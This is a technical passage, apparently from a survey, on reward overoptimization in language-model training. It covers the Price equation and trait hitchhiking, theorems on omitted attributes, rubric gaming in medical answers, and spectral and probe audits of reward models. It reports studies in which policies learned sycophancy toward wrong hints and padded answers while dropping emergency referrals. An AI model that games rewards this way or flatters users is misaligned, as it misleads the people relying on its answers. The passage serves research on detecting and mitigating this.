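Suppose, for instance, that answers of ordinary clarity are the most accurate. Muddled answers contain mistakes, and highly polished ones leave out necessary qualifications. Let clarity again have mean 0 and variance 1, and let answers with clarity $c$ have an average accuracy of $(1-c^2)/6$. Under the reference policy, accuracy averages zero and has no correlation with clarity. At strength $\alpha$, clarity has mean $\alpha$ and variance 1, so the average of $c^2$ is $1+\alpha^2$ and the average accuracy is $-\alpha^2/6$. The true reward changes by

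$$\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} = d\,(\sqrt2 - d)$$

It reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$, returns to zero at $\alpha = 2$, and falls to −1.5 at $\alpha = 3$. The curve has the same form as the $d(a-bd)$ that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N. The match isn't evidence that their proxies failed for this reason, since other changes in the covariance could produce a similar curve.

The example also shows that zero correlation is weaker than independence. An auditor who measured the correlation between accuracy and clarity in the reference policy would find none and predict a steady rise in the true reward. The auditor would have to repeat the measurement on the policy's new responses to see the covariance turn negative.

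What readers value can also change during training. Reflection's annotators rated fresh responses from the latest checkpoints every two weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that coverage of the request had the most influence on their preferences when the checkpoints were weak, but that coverage later mattered less and focus mattered more. A scorer that kept rewarding coverage as strongly as before would probably track these annotators' preferences less closely over time, even if it had been accurate at first.

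### The Price equation

The covariance identity describes exact optima, which real training doesn't reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms optimize substitutes that only approximate the KL-regularized objective. But a similar identity holds for any single training update, whatever the algorithm.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for what they call traits, meaning any property that someone can score in a prompt and response. Let $T_t$ be the average trait score after $t$ updates, and let

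$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

be the factor by which an update changes the probability of a response. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities also have to add up to one. If each response keeps the same trait score $s(x,y)$, then

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_t[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega, s)$$

For traits inside the network, such as the strength of a hidden activation, the score of a fixed response can also change by some amount $\Delta s$. The full equation has a second term for this:

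$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's fox breeding is a well-known example of the selection term. He bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models trait hitchhiking, where training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward doesn't target.

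The Price equation contains the earlier identity as a special case. If an update raises $\alpha$ by a tiny amount $\delta$, then $\omega \approx 1 + \delta\,(r - \bar r)$, and the selection term becomes $\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)$. In general, $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability, and it can differ between two responses with the same score.

### Tests on a table and on language models

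Soubki and colleagues first trained a policy consisting of a table of probabilities for 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. Each response had a hidden quality, and higher quality made a reward more likely. Some responses also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The team varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

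The Price equation necessarily reproduced these curves almost perfectly, because in a table small enough to enumerate, both sides of the equation are the same quantity calculated in two ways. The informative results are that the correlation with quality determined the direction of drift, and that small samples were enough to estimate the total change. With at least 64 sampled responses per update, the estimate was within about 0.005 of the true total.

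In the next experiment, the team trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group had no hints. To measure sycophancy, the team gave the model 512 new questions with wrong hints and checked how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it.

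Each condition had three runs. The policy ended up following almost every wrong hint in one run where hints were right 50% of the time, two runs at 75% and two at 90%. It showed almost no tendency to do so in runs where hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or where there were no hints. This makes sense because each question had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Above 25%, responses that match the hint earn more reward on average than guesses do. The Price estimate differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 in every condition, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

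The reward in this experiment wasn't blind in the usual sense, since it penalized every wrong answer. Following hints raised reward on the training questions and was harmful only where the hints were wrong. Repeated runs with equally accurate hints reached very different results, probably because the covariance depended on what the policy had already learned. If a model can do the arithmetic, it gets more reward by ignoring a hint that is right 75% of the time; otherwise, it gets more by following the hint. Measuring the covariance at the start would not have shown which skill a run would learn first.

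The third experiment tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during training on grade-school word problems. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden activations into many separate features, provided 32,768 candidates. The team chose the five most positively correlated with correctness before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five controls with near-zero correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so the transmission term was zero.

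Features with a positive correlation generally rose, and those with a negative correlation generally fell. Across the ten features and three runs, the Price estimate of each change correlated at 0.98 with the measured change, with a fitted slope of 1.02. As with the table, this agreement mainly shows that 512 samples are enough to estimate the terms. Most of the drift happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates. The share of correct training answers kept rising after that, and increased from 16% to 63% over the course of training. A developer who first checked for drift late in training would have found that these features were no longer changing much.

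When the researchers trained all the layers, transmission became important for some features. One feature correlated positively with correctness, and selection alone would have raised its average activation by about 0.10 over the first three updates. But the network also began to represent the same text with a weaker activation, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so the average fell overall. The researchers confirmed both effects on fresh samples in all three runs. A falling activation therefore doesn't prove that the policy's responses contain less of the corresponding quality.

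The Price equation can't forecast any of this, because calculating $\omega$ requires the policy after the update as well as before it. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring these pressures, so that researchers can compare explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that the diversity of training tasks is one such influence. In that model, reasoning about how to earn reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if the tasks are diverse enough.

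### How uncorrelated features can still move

Sampling noise is one reason a feature that is independent of the score can still move during training. In a batch of 128 responses, two independent features typically show a correlation of about ±0.09, so each update pushes accuracy slightly up or down. Over 100 updates these correlations mostly cancel and typically sum to about ±0.9, while a real correlation of −0.5 would sum to −50. Noise can therefore explain small drifts, and it should push repeated runs in different directions.

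In the run that trained all the layers, selection lowered all five control features during the first three updates, by 0.01 to 0.14, compared with 0.39 to 0.83 for the negatively correlated features. This probably wasn't noise, because at least three of the five fell by almost the same amounts in a second run. One possible reason is that the team calculated the starting correlations across all questions together, so a feature with no overall correlation with the reward could still have had one among the answers to each question. The features may also have been uncorrelated with the reward but not independent of it, or their correlations may have changed during training.

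Shared parameters could produce the same result. A language model can't adjust the probability of one response in isolation, because every update changes weights that affect all of its responses. For parameters $\theta$ and a small step of size $\eta$ that follows the gradient of the average score, the average of a feature changes by roughly

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[f]^\top\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r]$$

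Accuracy therefore moves whenever the weight changes that raise clarity also affect accuracy, even if the two are uncorrelated in the policy's current responses.

Suppose, for example, that a policy has two parameters. Its average clarity is $\theta_1$ and its average accuracy is $\theta_2 - 0.5\,\theta_1$, with independent random variation around both. The reward model scores only clarity. Clear answers are no less accurate than unclear ones, so the covariance between accuracy and the score is zero. But the first update raises $\theta_1$ by $\eta$ and leaves $\theta_2$ unchanged, so average clarity rises by $\eta$ and average accuracy falls by $0.5\,\eta$. The Price equation still holds, because the update reduced the probability of accurate answers relative to inaccurate ones with the same score, which makes $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, a)$ negative.

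In this example, a KL penalty would eventually reverse the drop in accuracy. Lower accuracy moves the policy away from the reference without increasing the reward, so at the optimum $\theta_2$ has risen enough to cancel the drop. If training stops early, part of the drop remains. Without a penalty, accuracy falls for as long as clarity rises. The simulated policy of Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues had no shared parameters of this kind, which may be why its unrewarded error did not drift.

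Behavior can also spread from one kind of task to another. Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user left out necessary information, so the model had to ask follow-up questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the model then began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. A natural explanation is that the behavior generalized from the first set of tasks, but the reward for ordinary conversation may have contributed. The developers reduced the problem by changing that reward to penalize common ways of gaming it, including needless follow-up questions. Such penalties can also shift optimization pressure to other features.

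Such spread can be beneficial. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that rewarding beneficial traits during reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. An auditor who measured covariances only on the training prompts would miss changes in those areas, good or bad.

The covariance identity takes the correlations between features in the reference policy's responses as given. An able model's clear answers may well also tend to be accurate, in which case rewarding clarity would improve accuracy. For accuracy to fall at the exact optimum, its covariance with the score must be negative at some point between the reference policy and that optimum. Limits on answer length or effort can make it negative.

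## Why omitted qualities are given up for rewarded ones

A response has limited room, and a policy can put only limited effort into it, so a sentence that explains a term takes the place of one that checks a claim. Among answers of the same length, clearer ones may therefore be less accurate. Accuracy would then covary negatively with the score, which would make it fall during optimization. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of such competition and shows when it must leave people worse off.

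### A model of competing attributes

The model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and people want more of each. For a language model, these can be features of a response, such as clarity and accuracy. The true reward $U(s)$ is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. No attribute can fall below its floor $b_i$, and all of them draw on the same resources:

$$C(s) \le 0$$

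The function $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of one leaves less for the others. The proxy reward is strictly increasing in some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. An optimizer changes the state until the proxy reward approaches its highest attainable value.

The first theorem says that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

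1. Suppose the state settles at $s^*$ with an omitted attribute above its floor. Optimization is complete, so no feasible state has a higher proxy reward.
2. Lower the omitted attribute slightly. The proxy reward stays the same, but $C$ falls, which frees some resources.
3. Use them to raise a rewarded attribute. Because $C$ is continuous, a small enough increase stays within the limit.
4. The proxy reward is now higher than at $s^*$, which contradicts step 1.

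Nothing in this argument requires a reward for low accuracy. Accuracy falls because it uses resources without adding to the score.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, of which $c$ make it clearer and $a$ make it more accurate. Each additional sentence of either kind helps less than the one before, so let the true reward be $\sqrt{c} + 3\sqrt{a}$ and the proxy reward $\sqrt{c}$.

| Sentences for clarity | Sentences for accuracy | Proxy reward | True reward |
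|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.49 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 8.94 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A policy that starts in the top row improves at first and then gets worse, much like the policies Gao and colleagues measured. Replacing the last accuracy sentence raises the proxy reward by 0.16 and lowers the true reward by 2.84.

### When the true reward must fall

The true reward can stay high even when an omitted attribute falls to its minimum. For example, optimizing a reward model that scored only accuracy would lead to the top row, where the true reward is close to its maximum.

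The second theorem gives conditions under which every incomplete proxy does harm. Suppose that, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Then optimization eventually pushes the true reward below a given $u$ if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or bad.

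The proof reuses the earlier trade, which gives up some of an omitted attribute for a rewarded one. A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so some state in the set has the highest proxy reward. Making this trade from that state produces a feasible state with a higher proxy reward, which must therefore lie outside the set. Once the optimizer reaches a state with a higher proxy reward than any in the set, it can return only by lowering its proxy reward.

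Compactness fails if the terms of the trade never change. Suppose the true reward is $c + 3a$ and $c + a$ cannot exceed 10. Moving a unit of resources from accuracy to clarity always lowers the true reward by 2, and moving it back always raises it by 2. Rewarding clarity alone is harmful here, but rewarding accuracy alone is beneficial. What matters is each attribute's sensitivity, the true reward it adds per unit of resources:

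$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

This is 1 for clarity and 3 for accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the sets are compact if $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms, every attribute always has some minimum cost, and every sensitivity declines toward zero as its attribute grows. Even the most valuable attribute then eventually becomes worth less than what it displaces.

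### How well the premises fit language models

The theorems describe unlimited optimization, but a KL penalty stops the policy earlier. In the ten-sentence example, the last step raises the proxy reward by only 0.16. This multiplies the odds of the last row over the one above it by 1.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by more than 200 when $\beta$ is 0.03. In a related result, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy still improves on the current state if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

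To stop optimization in time, a developer has to know where the true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, so a developer could safely stop at the first decline. The only assumption the paper states about the true reward is that it is bounded, which can't be enough. Suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean $\theta$ that grows with optimization, and an answer with score $x$ has a true reward of $1 + \sin x$. The average true reward is then $1 + e^{-1/2}\sin\theta$, which rises and falls repeatedly as $\theta$ grows. Real rewards are unlikely to oscillate like this, but a single turning point is still only an empirical pattern.

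The resource limit is also only approximate. A policy that uses its ten sentences badly can become both clearer and more accurate. A policy can also write more, which makes its output less concise. A quality can disappear even without a literal limit. For example, no further step could raise the score of the policy that collapsed to an empty sentence.

It matters that the proxy is assumed to be strictly increasing, because a proxy that levels off stops rewarding the policy for giving up accuracy to gain more clarity. If clarity earned nothing beyond four sentences, the policy could use the other six for accuracy, for a true reward of 9.35. The proxy reward would not make it do so, although a KL penalty would favor whatever the reference policy did with those six sentences.

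The model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be too simple. The paper gives a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization drives the true value to its minimum.

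A small weight on accuracy helps little in the ten-sentence example. If $\sqrt{c}$ and $\sqrt{a}$ have weights 0.96 and 0.03, which weight decay produced in the earlier example, the highest-scoring answer devotes about a hundredth of a sentence to accuracy. Its true reward is about 3.5, barely above the 3.16 for an answer that omits accuracy entirely.

Cross and colleagues also show that in a finite world where no state is perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one state. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. The proxy assigns the correct value to three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. Training may be unlikely to produce such a proxy, however.

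Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the optimizer hold the omitted attributes constant, so that a suitable proxy reward rises only when the true reward does. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity. This works if revisions are frequent relative to the speed of optimization and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. For example, with five sentences of each kind, accuracy has a sensitivity of 0.67 and clarity 0.22, so the proxy should reward accuracy. At the best allocation, both sensitivities are 0.5.

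### Whether a narrower reward is safer

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected value of one while lowering that of the other. A developer might hope that an incomplete proxy has this property with respect to the true reward, so that it fails to reward some improvements but never rewards a decline.

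"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it is unhackable, meaning that the robot can never increase the proxy reward by doing something worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 and the other two together are worth 2. Omitting rooms is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

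The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model assigns probabilities to answers, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The proxy never ranks a worse answer above a better one. A policy that always gives the second answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that gives the first answer 20% of the time and the third 80% of the time has a higher proxy reward (0.2) but a lower true reward (0.6).

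Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the available policies include an open set, meaning that their probabilities can shift slightly in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this with gradients. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't prevent this, because they include an open set too.

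Finite sets of policies are an exception. For these, an unhackable proxy that values some policies differently and doesn't simply reproduce the true ranking always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts, treated as points, don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition to correct the original statement. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the points lie on one line, any reward function can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or value them all equally, so a proxy can't simplify the true ranking without valuing all the policies equally.

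The exception could apply to a developer choosing among a few saved checkpoints, but it doesn't guarantee that a learned reward model will be one of the safe proxies. Hackability also doesn't mean that hacking will happen, as Skalse and colleagues emphasize, because training may never make the harmful change.

### Omitted and misjudged criteria in rubrics

Developers can see what a rubric omits because they can read its criteria. A policy can score too high because the judge wrongly credits a criterion or because no criterion covers some quality. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three frontier models judge with the same rubrics, which exposed misjudged criteria, and then without them, which exposed omissions.

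With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In a typical error, the judge credited an answer that met only one of two requirements, or inferred a claim that was not in the answer.

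The stronger judge did not solve the problem of omissions. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original model 78.4% of the time without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that require checking correctness or avoiding something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose by 14.9 points for the first group and fell by 2.0 points for the second.

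The stronger judge still reduced the damage. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points with it and by 2.26 with the weaker one. The team also proposes a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes answers with access to the rubric, and the signal measures how much less probable those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. The signal correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97, but those scores depend on the same rubric, so they can't show what it omits.

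A quality can also suffer when the rubric gives it too little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat rubrics and tracked the scores for different kinds of criteria separately. The total score kept rising while the conciseness score fell steadily. The rubrics included criteria for conciseness, but other criteria that were more numerous or more heavily weighted dominated the total.

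### Cheap criteria and a missed critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this kind of compensation in medical advice. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a missed emergency referral by mentioning easier items, such as staying hydrated. The study trained Qwen models on such rewards and tested them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. A language model scored the answers for coverage, using the benchmark's detailed criteria for each question, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

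Training the 4-billion-parameter model raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria.

Small edits to the untrained model's answers showed that the incentive existed before training. Naming an additional item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect, because no criterion forbade it.

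The study then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
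| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights made little difference. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning. Changing how the judge combined the criteria helped much more, even with the same wording.

Joint groups, which give reward only if all their criteria hold, change which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose a group has three criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under an equally weighted sum, the same small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward equally. If all three criteria must hold, the expected reward is the product of the probabilities, so the gain from such an increase is proportional to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the hard criterion and $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ for each easy one.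 The failure clauses void a whole group under certain conditions, such as delaying urgent care, and can therefore cover some omissions.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost when training with a weighted sum. Its reward still adds up the groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying others, which plausibly explains the remaining deficit. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Merging everything into one group didn't improve appropriateness further, and in about two-thirds of the batches, all the answers to a prompt then received the same reward, which gives the policy nothing to learn from.

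The loss also depended on the domain. In a separate comparison, training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Training on rewarded qualities therefore often reduced omitted ones in these experiments, but not always.

### Varying and revising the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same subset for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded less reliably. Yang, Guo and colleagues measured quality on outside benchmarks with a stronger judge than the one used in training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, removing about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine.

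Most of the benefit of dropout came from a smaller decline in quality after its peak. In science, quality fell 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without it. Dropout rates of 30% to 50% generally worked best, and in medicine, a 60% rate was slightly worse than no dropout. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because at least one copy often remains. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes them half the time, which further improved quality.

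Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. If the full rubric gives an answer an advantage of $u$ before scaling, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria gives it an average advantage of $(1-f)u$, so a quality that contributes nothing to $u$ still contributes nothing. Dropout does make it harder to exploit the criteria in the rubric, including those the judge applies wrongly.

To address qualities that few criteria cover, Xia and colleagues group the criteria into broad dimensions, standardize each dimension's scores across answers to the same prompt, and average the dimensions with equal weight. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, this raised the late-training average from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 69.5 for the better dropout setting. On HealthBench, where the training rubrics had been more balanced, the two methods scored almost the same, at 55.7 and 55.5. Changing the weights did not help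 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and Yang, Guo and colleagues found that giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most worked worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. The benefit of reweighting evidently depends on which criteria gain influence.

To account for qualities the rubric omits, Xia and colleagues add the part of a preference reward model's score that the rubric scores can't predict. This may restore an omitted quality, but only if the reward model can detect it.

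*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. For instance, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. After repeated rounds, the revised rubrics agreed with known preferences on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so longer checklists don't explain the improvement.

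Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of constructing actual bad answers. Policies trained with the revised rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, covering three policy models and five measures. The procedure can still miss any defect that the attacking model doesn't try or the confirming model doesn't recognize. It also can't anticipate everything a policy will learn to do. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, much like the repeated updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed.

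## Finding blind directions inside the reward model

A developer can read a rubric to see what it leaves out, but a learned reward model has billions of weights and no list of criteria. An auditor with white-box access to the weights and hidden states can measure how much a direction varied in the preference data. The auditor can also test whether the hidden state carries information about a feature, and whether the reward head $w$ uses that information to compute the score. For example, a probe may easily recover a response's accuracy from the hidden state even though accuracy has no effect on the score.

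### Measuring how well the data cover a response

Directions along which the answers in preference pairs hardly differ have small eigenvalues. Spectral methods use eigenvalues to estimate how far to trust the score of a new response. An early example comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. It has three steps:

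1. Run every response in the preference data through the trained reward model and save its final hidden state $\phi$.
2. Combine the hidden states into one matrix, $M = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes $M$ invertible.
3. For a new response with hidden state $\phi$, calculate the uncertainty

$$U = b\,\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}$$

The factor $b$ depends on the data and on the desired level of confidence. If $M$ has eigenvectors $u_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, then

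$$U^2 = b^2\sum_j \frac{(u_j^\top\phi)^2}{\mu_j}$$

A response therefore gets a high uncertainty if it lies far along a direction with a small eigenvalue.

The formula comes from a bound on the head's error. Suppose the true reward is linear in the hidden state, with weights $w^*$, and that the error $\delta = w^* - w$ satisfies $\delta^\top M\delta \le b^2$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $|\delta^\top\phi| \le U$, so the score is wrong by at most $U$. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an added constant, for infinitely wide neural networks whose neural tangent kernel (a matrix describing the network's training) is positive definite. Real reward models have finite width, so the evidence for using $U$ on them is mainly experimental.

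In the first experiment, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxy and the policy had 7 billion each. Zhang and colleagues saved responses every 10 steps of PPO training on Anthropic's assistant dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and true reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially for summaries.

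They then used the uncertainty in training, in a method called AdvPO. Let $g$ be the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus that of a set of acceptable reference responses. AdvPO optimizes the policy against the worst head within the confidence region, which replaces the average score advantage $w^\top g$ with

$$w^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

The penalty therefore grows as the policy's average response moves away from the references, and it grows fastest along poorly covered directions. It is weaker than a penalty applied to each response separately, because deviations in opposite directions cancel in the average.

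GPT-4 and human judges compared the resulting policies. For summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. For dialogues, it won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. The reference responses contributed much of the gain for summaries, where AdvPO beat a version without them 74% to 17%. PPO with the same references is a fairer comparison, and AdvPO beat it 55% to 39% for summaries and 35.5% to 25% for dialogues.

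### Why poor coverage is different from blindness

The formula for $U$ doesn't contain the head $w$, so $U$ measures only coverage. Two reward models with the same hidden states will have the same uncertainty for every response, even if one gives accuracy its full weight and the other gives it none.

If labelers overlook factual errors, for example, the accuracy direction can have a large eigenvalue but a weight near zero. An inaccurate answer then gets a low uncertainty estimate, even though the reward model barely penalizes its errors.

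The matrix $M$ can make an uncovered direction look covered, because it adds up single responses instead of the differences within pairs. Suppose that accuracy varies between questions with a variance of 1, but two answers to the same question typically differ by only 0.02. In 10,000 pairs, the 20,000 responses contribute about 20,000 to the entry for accuracy in $M$, while the squared differences within pairs add up to only 4. If we leave out $b$ and $\lambda$, moving one unit along accuracy adds an uncertainty of 0.007 when computed from $M$ and 0.5 when computed from the differences. The second figure is the relevant one, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences within pairs.

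An auditor can account for the reward head by calculating $w^\top u_j$ for each direction $u_j$ with a small eigenvalue. A value near zero means that the score hardly depends on the direction, while a large value means that it depends on a weight the data did not determine. To tell whether a near-zero value indicates blindness, the auditor must also find out what the direction represents and whether readers care about it.

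A related proposal concerns directions that a network doesn't use at all. Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, wants to detect changes in a language model after fine-tuning without any labels. Collect the activations of one layer as the rows of a matrix $H$, and let the columns of $V_0$ span the directions in which these activations are zero, so that $HV_0 = 0$. After fine-tuning, the same layer produces activations $\hat H$. The proposed measure is the share of their energy (sum of squares) that lies in the formerly silent directions:

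$$\frac{\|\hat H V_0\|_F^2}{\|\hat H\|_F^2}$$

A similar calculation could compare a reward model's activations on preference data with its activations on a policy's new responses. It would show when the new responses produce activations along directions that the preference data never did. This calculation would also measure coverage, because it doesn't use the reward head.

Pandey's paper leaves experiments to a companion study, and one conclusion of its first theorem doesn't follow from the proof. With $G = (\hat H - H)^\top(\hat H - H)$, the proof shows that the energy in $k$ silent directions lies between $k$ times the smallest and $k$ times the largest eigenvalue of $G$. Pandey concludes that any leakage makes the smallest eigenvalue positive, but leakage only guarantees that the largest one is positive. For example, if fine-tuning changes the activations along only one of two silent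 directions, the leakage is positive but the smallest eigenvalue is still zero.

The proposed alarm threshold is also lenient. It comes from a model in which activations are random noise, equally strong in every direction. With 10,000 activations, 4,096 dimensions and 100 silent directions, the alarm triggers only when the silent directions hold about 2.5% of the energy, which is roughly their share when energy is spread evenly across all directions. A much smaller amount could be a real change, because the original activations had no energy in those directions.

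### Comparing a probe with the reward head

Spectral methods produce directions without names. Probing starts from a named feature and looks for its direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, for instance to separate accurate from inaccurate answers. One common version takes the difference between the two groups' average hidden states:

$$p = \frac{\bar\phi_{\text{accurate}} - \bar\phi_{\text{inaccurate}}}{\|\bar\phi_{\text{accurate}} - \bar\phi_{\text{inaccurate}}\|}$$

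If projections onto $p$ separate the groups on new examples, the hidden state represents accuracy, or at least something correlated with it. The auditor then compares $p$ with the head. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, does this by computing the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine near zero means the score hardly changes along $p$.

For the final hidden state, the comparison is closely related to something an auditor can measure without white-box access. Because the score is linear,

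$$w^\top(\bar\phi_{\text{accurate}} - \bar\phi_{\text{inaccurate}}) = \bar r_{\text{accurate}} - \bar r_{\text{inaccurate}}$$

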